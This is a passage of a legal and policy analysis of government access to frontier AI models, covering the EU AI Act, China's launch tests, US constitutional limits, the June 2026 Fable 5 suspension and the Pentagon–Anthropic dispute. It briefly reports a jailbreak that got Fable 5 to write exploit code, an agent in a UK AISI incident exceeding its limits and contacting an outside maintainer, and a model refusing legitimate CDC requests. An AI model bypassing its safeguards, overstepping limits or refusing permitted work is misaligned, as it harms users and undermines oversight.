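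Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission can also require a company to comply with its other duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it can open talks with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

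These powers are much stronger than anything in the American order, but they mostly begin later. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it does not give the AI Office a general right to test every frontier model before release. Developers that sign the European code commit to sending the office a report on their model's risks by the time they release it, but this does not give the office access to the model.

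In October 2026 this limit was disputed in connection with the Hugging Face break-in. Some lawyers thought the Act did not apply, because the break-in happened during an internal test. A Commission official replied that it would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This interpretation would not entitle the AI Office to examine a model that had stayed inside its test environment, and no court has ruled on it yet.

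So far the Commission has mainly used its power to request information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

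The requests may have had less legal force than their recipients feared. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the Act's enforcement rules, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. However, Mondaq describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as binding and says developers can be fined for ignoring them.

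The Commission questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about safety. As of October it had not established a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. By early December there was no public sign that it had begun evaluating a model under Article 92, although it might not announce the start of an evaluation.

The AI Office is still working out how outsiders should examine models from within the companies that develop them. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on these embedded evaluations, which METR piloted in March 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see models used only inside the company, and how long they should stay. Such access could reveal dangers well before release, but the call only seeks proposals and does not require companies to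 admit anyone.

### China's assessment before public launch

China requires approval before many AI services reach the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements cover most public chatbots. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet content. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing.

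The company does much of the testing itself. It submits an assessment report to the regulator's provincial office, with materials such as its data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials may also try the service before the national regulator completes the filing.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets the pass marks. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

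Officials can also demand explanations of a service's training data and algorithms, and the company must provide technical help. The officials must by law keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. The authorities can warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

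The document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair commercial practices and infringements of other people's rights. Its tests mostly measure whether answers are acceptable, so they resemble safeguard tests more than capability evaluations. They do not establish whether a model could take over a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a state-backed standards body updated in September 2025, discusses such misuse and the loss of control over AI, but it is guidance and not a condition of launch.

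The Chinese rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses just for research. If a company later publishes the weights of a model whose service passed the filing tests, anyone can train away the refusals that got the service through, and the tests do not measure what the model can do without them.

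## Limits on forcing a developer to give access

Suppose Congress required every developer of a frontier model to give a federal agency a version with the safeguards off, for testing, 30 days before release, and fined the developer for each day it was late. The closest real proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30.

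Three amendments to the US Constitution bear on a law that would force a developer to give the government access to its models. The Fourth limits searches, the Fifth makes the government pay for property it takes, and the First protects speech. No settled case law covers compulsory testing of AI models, so lawyers have to reason from cases about hotels, pesticides and encryption.

### Searches, and the chance to object first

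The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant. An inspection to check whether a business follows safety rules is an administrative search, and inspectors can carry one out without suspecting anyone of an offence. But the business must usually have a chance to object before complying.

The leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and officers could arrest an owner who refused. The US Supreme Court (2015) struck the rule down by five votes to four. A business must be able to get "pre-compliance review before a neutral decision maker" unless there is consent or an emergency, as Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) quotes the ruling. An agency can still issue a subpoena without a hearing, and a judge becomes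 involved only if the business objects.

The imagined statute has the same defect as the hotel rule if its fines start on the day a developer refuses. A developer with a serious legal objection would have to hand over the model or pay fines while it argued its case. US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill sets the fine at no less than $1 million a day. Congress could fix the imagined statute by letting developers challenge an order in court and suspending the fines until the judge rules. The government would lose little, because the statute could also keep the model off the market during the challenge, though a long delay would strengthen the developer's First Amendment objections.

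Alternatively, the government could argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a car junkyard on this ground. Such inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also serve some of the functions of a warrant, by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

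Frontier AI fits the exception for closely regulated industries poorly. By 2015 the US Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which pose no comparable risk to the public. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception. A model that can break into company networks is more dangerous than a hotel, but the AI industry has almost no history of federal regulation. In *Burger* the Court accepted junkyard rules with a short history because New York had long regulated scrap and second-hand dealers. AI developers have no obvious counterpart to those older trades.

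A statute that offers review is therefore much safer than one that relies on the exception. Specifying the models covered, the date of handover and the kinds of test would also help, instead of letting officials demand anything at any time. The government might argue that testing a product is not a search, and compare the tests to the trial data that drug companies must submit before selling a medicine. That argument is more convincing when testers use an interface than when they enter a developer's offices or read its internal systems.

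### When disclosing a secret is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as private property under this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its pesticides so it could sell them. It objected to rules that let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

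The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it. From then until the end of September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After that, a new law specified how the EPA could use and disclose the data, so a company that still applied had accepted those known terms in return for permission to sell.

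An AI developer's trade secrets might include its model weights, training methods and filter design. Their value depends on keeping them from competitors, so confidential testing by an agency does far less damage than publication or a leak to a rival. Access through an interface exposes much less than a copy of the weights. The imagined statute would be strongest if it required only the access needed for the tests and guaranteed confidentiality, although that guarantee would help the developer claim compensation if officials broke it.

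Congress could instead warn developers from the start that the agency may share what it learns, as the 1978 pesticide law did. Later rulings make that riskier. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a government benefit that could be granted in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. The Court said *Monsanto* was different because it concerned dangerous pesticides. The government would have to persuade a court that a frontier model is dangerous in the way a pesticide is, which may be plausible for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

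The usual remedy for a taking is compensation afterwards, so a developer that fears disclosure normally can't use the Takings Clause to stop the tests. Compensation may come years after a competitor has used the secret. If hackers steal a model from the agency, the developer may not be compensated at all, because a taking generally requires a deliberate government act or the foreseeable result of one.

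### What officials must keep secret

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act itself, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure.

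The Act leaves gaps that matter for model testing. It mainly covers government employees, so an agency that hires a private laboratory needs to impose secrecy by contract. Another law can authorise a disclosure that the Act would otherwise punish. The Act also does not cover the agency's own use of a secret, so an official who used one developer's methods to improve a government model might not break it.

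Journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether information can qualify without that promise, which is another reason for the statute to include one.

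This protects the files a developer hands over better than it protects the agency's own conclusions. If the agency's testers find that a model can take over a network, the agency produced that finding rather than obtaining it from the developer. The agency could still withhold the parts that reveal the developer's secrets, and classification could protect the rest.

### Is a model speech?

Developers could argue that the statute compels them to speak. xAI made a similar argument, along with a takings claim, when it sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The imagined statute is easier to defend because the developer gives the model to an agency privately and tells the public nothing. A demand for written opinions about the model's risks would be easier to challenge than a demand for the model itself.

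A developer that has never made a version of its model without safeguards could argue that forcing it to make one is compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after the FBI got a court order requiring the company to write software that would weaken the locks on a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, so no appeal court decided the point. Many developers already make versions without safeguards for their own tests, though, and a statute that required access only to existing versions would largely avoid the problem.

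Another argument is that the model itself is speech. Its best precedent is a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who challenged the government's rule that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the program's source code was speech and that the licence rule was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

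The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute a model's weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read, unlike source code, which people write and can read. Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that it protects many of them, because companies use models to communicate and users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replies that outputs are not the developer's speech, since the developer neither chooses nor knows what the model will produce. If he is right, the statute hardly affects speech.

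Developers can also object to the 30-day wait as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing until an official allows it. American courts are very suspicious of such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must decide quickly and can keep a film off the screen only by going to court and proving its case. Developers who publish open weights have the best claim to this protection, since their release looks most like publication.

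The government would reply that it is regulating what the software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted the program's function. Under that approach, the government must show an important interest and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

Under the imagined statute, the developer can publish the model once the 30 days are over, whatever the tests found. That makes the statute easier to defend in court but less useful against a dangerous model. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which looks much more like needing official permission. But their bill allows release if the government misses its deadline, so officials could not block a model just by doing nothing. Anthropic's draft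 bill comes closest to the safeguards in *Freedman*, because the government would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a model.

### The European comparison

In the European Union, the developer's main protection is proportionality. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, officials may restrict a company's property or its freedom to do business only as far as a legitimate aim requires. If the AI Office can answer its question through an interface, a demand for the weights would be hard to justify. The AI Act also requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it.

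A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul an unlawful decision, and the EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act. Going to court does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company that does not want to comply in the meantime must ask for interim relief. In a 2015 case about surprise inspections of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the EU's highest court held that full review afterwards can make up for the lack of a judge's approval beforehand. American law would let the developer object earlier, while the EU requires officials to justify more closely how much they ask for. If officials unlawfully leak a secret, the company can sue the EU for damages.

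### Pressure without a statute

A government that can't order a developer to give access might still pressure it to agree. Consent removes most of the constitutional problems, but only if it is voluntary. An official who threatens to use an unrelated power unless the developer cooperates is trying to coerce it into giving access that the law does not let the government demand.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the main recent ruling on such threats. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with the gun-rights group. The group alleged that she also privately offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it cut those links. All nine justices agreed that officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce others in order to punish or suppress its speech.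 Courts consider the official's power and choice of words, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient understood the message.

The ruling protects speech, so it only partly helps an AI developer. If an official threatened a developer because of its public criticism of the government, *Vullo* would apply directly. If the official only wanted to test a model, the developer would first have to show that the demand was an attack on its speech, and it is uncertain whether a model is speech. The developer might do better to argue that the official had no legal authority for the threat, or that consent given under threat does not count under the Fourth Amendment. Even a developer that wins on the law may not recover damages. An appeals court later held that Vullo herself was immune from them because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

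### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

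Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was also easy to get round in principle. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from using the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

**The disputed facts.** Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and the company's account that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive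 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

Anthropic later tested whether older and weaker models could reproduce the Amazon technique's results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

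The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

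The letter cited a rule on exports for military-intelligence use in specified countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the military-intelligence rule is a poor match for a worldwide ban and notes that the letter did not identify any such use.

The more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did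 not clearly do so.

The government had two plausible replies. The first is that foreign companies can train imitations of a model on its answers, so access might slowly release the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts this, because the rules do not treat releasing a finished program as exporting its source code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. The second, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. The government's legal case was strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights.

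Four representatives from both parties, including the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, asked many of the same questions on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the required notice process, whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access.

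Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also said that the model and its answers were arguably "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions to preserve the free flow of ideas. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let courts review agencies, which would be an obstacle to a similar case.

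On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after about 18 days offline, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited.

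By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had led another part of the same department to stop the model.

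Lutnick's conditions included more than the filter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a large share of computing power for government tests and research.

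### Whether the access is still voluntary

Anthropic says it had worked with US officials and UK AISI to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, so the suspension was not a punishment for keeping the government out. The suspension shows that a developer can cooperate and still lose its product three days after launch, without the government explaining its evidence in writing. It doesn't prove that a developer will lose its product if it refuses a test.

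It is harder to say whether Anthropic made its new promises freely. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, so it might have offered much of this anyway. But it announced the promises on the day the controls ended, after more than two weeks in which the official it was negotiating with could decide whether its best model stayed on the market. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Executive Order 14409, issued four weeks earlier, had ruled out using its framework to create a licensing system.

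American early access is thus voluntary in that no law requires it, but developers negotiate with a government that has shown it can stop a model within hours. A clear statute might leave developers freer than they are now, even if it made testing compulsory, because they would know what they had to provide and could challenge excessive demands.

Such a statute would help only if officials could not bypass it. Anthropic's draft bill would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But going to a judge first would take time. Lutnick's order took effect immediately, and a government facing a truly dangerous model would not want to wait weeks for a hearing. An emergency order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it would preserve most of that speed, and would have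 forced the government to defend its evidence against Fable 5 in June.

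## Keeping model testing apart from surveillance

An access agreement is between a government and a developer, but early access could also harm the model's users, who have no part in the agreement, in at least four ways. Officials could read users' conversations or the model's training data. A security service could use a version of the model without safeguards in its own operations. It could also keep software flaws found in testing secret so that its spies could exploit them. Finally, officials testing the model could press the developer to change the model's answers.

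### What has happened and what is only possible

There is no public evidence that government testers have read users' conversations through early access. Police do get such records in criminal investigations, and in October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data. Testers are more likely to come across personal information in training data, which can include web pages about private people and, at some companies, users' earlier chats. Developers have shared little of this data so far. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies in the voluntary US framework may face more probing questions about it.

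There is also no public evidence that an agency has used a test copy in an operation. Agencies can get capable models openly. Anthropic makes Claude Gov for national-security users, with fewer restrictions than its commercial models. It also gave government partners access to Mythos, and news reports in April 2026 said that the NSA had begun deploying the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). UK AISI published its first test of Mythos Preview the same month, so the NSA was reportedly deploying the model while the UK government was still testing its dangers.

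Governments have kept software flaws secret to use them for espionage, though no known case began with a model test. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only in early 2017, after someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The tool appeared online in April, and in May the WannaCry malware used it to spread through companies and British hospitals that had not installed Microsoft's patch.

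Governments have also put pressure on what models say, but through rules on sale and purchase. China requires models to give acceptable answers before public launch. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. It could use the same method on American models, but there is no public sign that CAISI or UK AISI has made anything conditional on a model's political answers.

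### Following the data through a test

In a normal test, testers send the model questions or tasks they wrote themselves. The model calculates everything it returns, including any token probabilities or activations, from that input. The transcript and the report to the developer therefore contain no user records.

The Pentagon's checks suggest that even testing a model for sensitive work doesn't require user data. Before the department uses a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers test the model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't see the prompts.

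Model testing can still collect personal information by accident. Models memorise fragments of their training data, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Agents with internet access can also interact with people outside the test. During UK AISI's July 2026 incident, an agent argued with a real software maintainer, whose replies became part of the test's records.

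Some requests would bring in other people's data on purpose.

| Request | Why officials might want it | Whose data it exposes | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse logs, meaning conversations the developer flagged as abuse | To learn how criminals get past safeguards | Suspects, and people flagged by mistake | The attack method, rewritten without personal details |
| Incident transcripts | To learn how an agent exceeded its limits | Customers whose files the agent handled, and outsiders it contacted | A redacted transcript, or a replay with invented data |
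| Live monitoring | To notice an attack as it happens | Every user | The developer monitors and reports specific threats |
| Searches of training data | To find out what dangerous material the model learned from | Anyone who appears in the data | The developer runs the search and returns totals |

The case for an exception is strongest for incident transcripts, because the detail that explains a failure may be in the file that someone would redact. These transcripts also need the most care, because the October 2026 guidance on agents encourages operators to report incidents to the NSA as well as CAISI. A safety report could therefore include a customer's documents and send them to an intelligence agency.

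### The law on users' conversations

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to anyone, or giving other customer records to the government. Companies may share this information with consent, in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, or to protect their own service. Otherwise officials need legal process, in practice a warrant for the contents of messages, a court order for many other records, and a subpoena for basic details such as a name. None of these exceptions or procedures would allow a company to send a testing agency a live feed of everyone's conversations.

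Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computing in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers chatbots. One part protects data that a company holds solely to store or process it for a customer, so it may not cover a developer that reserves the right to train on conversations. A developer might also claim to be the recipient of what users type, which would allow it to consent to disclosure. These doubts are a good reason to write a ban on sharing user data into the access agreement.

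The Fourth Amendment may protect users where the Act does not. Under older rulings, people had little claim to privacy in records they gave to a business, such as the phone numbers they dialled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history, because it reveals so much about a person's life. Conversations with a chatbot can also reveal illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and they resemble email, for which a federal appeals court required a warrant in 2010. The government could reply that the Court called *Carpenter* a narrow decision and that users choose what to type, whereas a phone records its location automatically. That argument is weaker for whole conversations than for a list of log-in times. If officials told the developer to read the conversations for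 them, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and apply the same limits.

Foreign-intelligence law is more permissive. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress must renew periodically, lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year but does not issue a warrant for each target. Congress widened the range of companies covered in 2024, and a chatbot provider could plausibly qualify. Officials must believe each target is a foreigner outside the country, and the purpose must be foreign intelligence, so the law does not authorise bulk collection to evaluate a model. But an agency with this power does not need early access to a model to read a foreign target's chats. Banning user data from testing would stop agencies from using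 tests to obtain those chats, but they could still obtain them under Section 702.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes purpose limitation a duty of the company. A developer that stored a conversation to provide its service cannot freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. It needs a legal basis to share the conversation, and it may share only what is necessary. A demand from an American agency is not enough on its own. The EU recognises foreign orders only when they rest on an international agreement, although another ground for the transfer may exist. The AI Office follows a parallel regulation with the same principles. National security lies largely outside EU law, but in 2020 the EU's highest court held that privacy rules still apply when a state orders communications companies to pass data to its security services.

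### The NSA as tester and user

A safety tester looks for dangerous abilities and software flaws so that someone can restrict the abilities and repair the flaws, while an intelligence officer may prefer to leave both as they are. The NSA employs people in both roles, and it also decides which models count as covered frontier models.

Three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed a directive that gives the NSA further reason to want the models for its own use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gives the NSA a role in red teaming with willing companies, writing standard test methods, and setting up exchanges through which security agencies share models and data for their missions. The text neither requires nor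 forbids adding test copies to those exchanges.

The executive order leaves the same gap. Its protections for access, listed in the Federal Register text, do not mention users' data or privacy. They do include requirements on "use", and the unpublished framework could include a ban on operational deployment among these.

NSPM-11 bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and keeps commanders responsible for compliance. The surveillance clause forbids only what is already unauthorised or illegal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to equip soldiers and intelligence staff while ensuring responsible use. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, calls the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential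 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Biden-era memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced came with a list of prohibited uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, which may contain further rules that the public cannot read.

Developers have some reason to be suspicious when an intelligence agency helps test their models. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method of generating random numbers that NIST, CAISI's parent body, had adopted as a standard. NIST withdrew the method the next year. A presidential review group recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and offensive sides.

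The security agencies still have a strong argument for sharing. An analyst who has watched foreign hackers break into a power company knows which steps are difficult and can help CAISI build a realistic range. Britain already works this way. The NCSC, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, is part of an intelligence agency. Operators also find failures that testers miss. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had good reason to ask. A tester who finds that a model can defeat a military network's defences should tell the people who run that network the same day.

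In all these examples, testers receive knowledge or defenders receive warnings. None requires giving an espionage unit the test copy of the model, the transcripts or a list of unfixed flaws.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 directs security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or block a system the military depends on. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reads the clause as aimed at developers that want to limit how the government uses their products. By June 2026, the Pentagon had spent months in conflict with one such developer.

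American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the military used Claude.

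In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people.

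The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the president and his commanders, and that no supplier should be able to veto a lawful operation. It complained that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the court the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

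On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

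An official's four-page memo justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. The government then cited the risk that the company would tamper with a future version instead. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

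On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not "an adversary" under Section 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by one, and that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

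On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

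The two results can both stand because the statutes differ, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions. Its ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Anthropic from the whole government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

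The judges also differed on how much testing can prove. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it and had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. At the May hearing in Washington, two judges thought the model's unpredictability might justify the government's concern. One called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority's later reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A company that wants military business now has a reason to supply a version of its model that refuses fewer requests.

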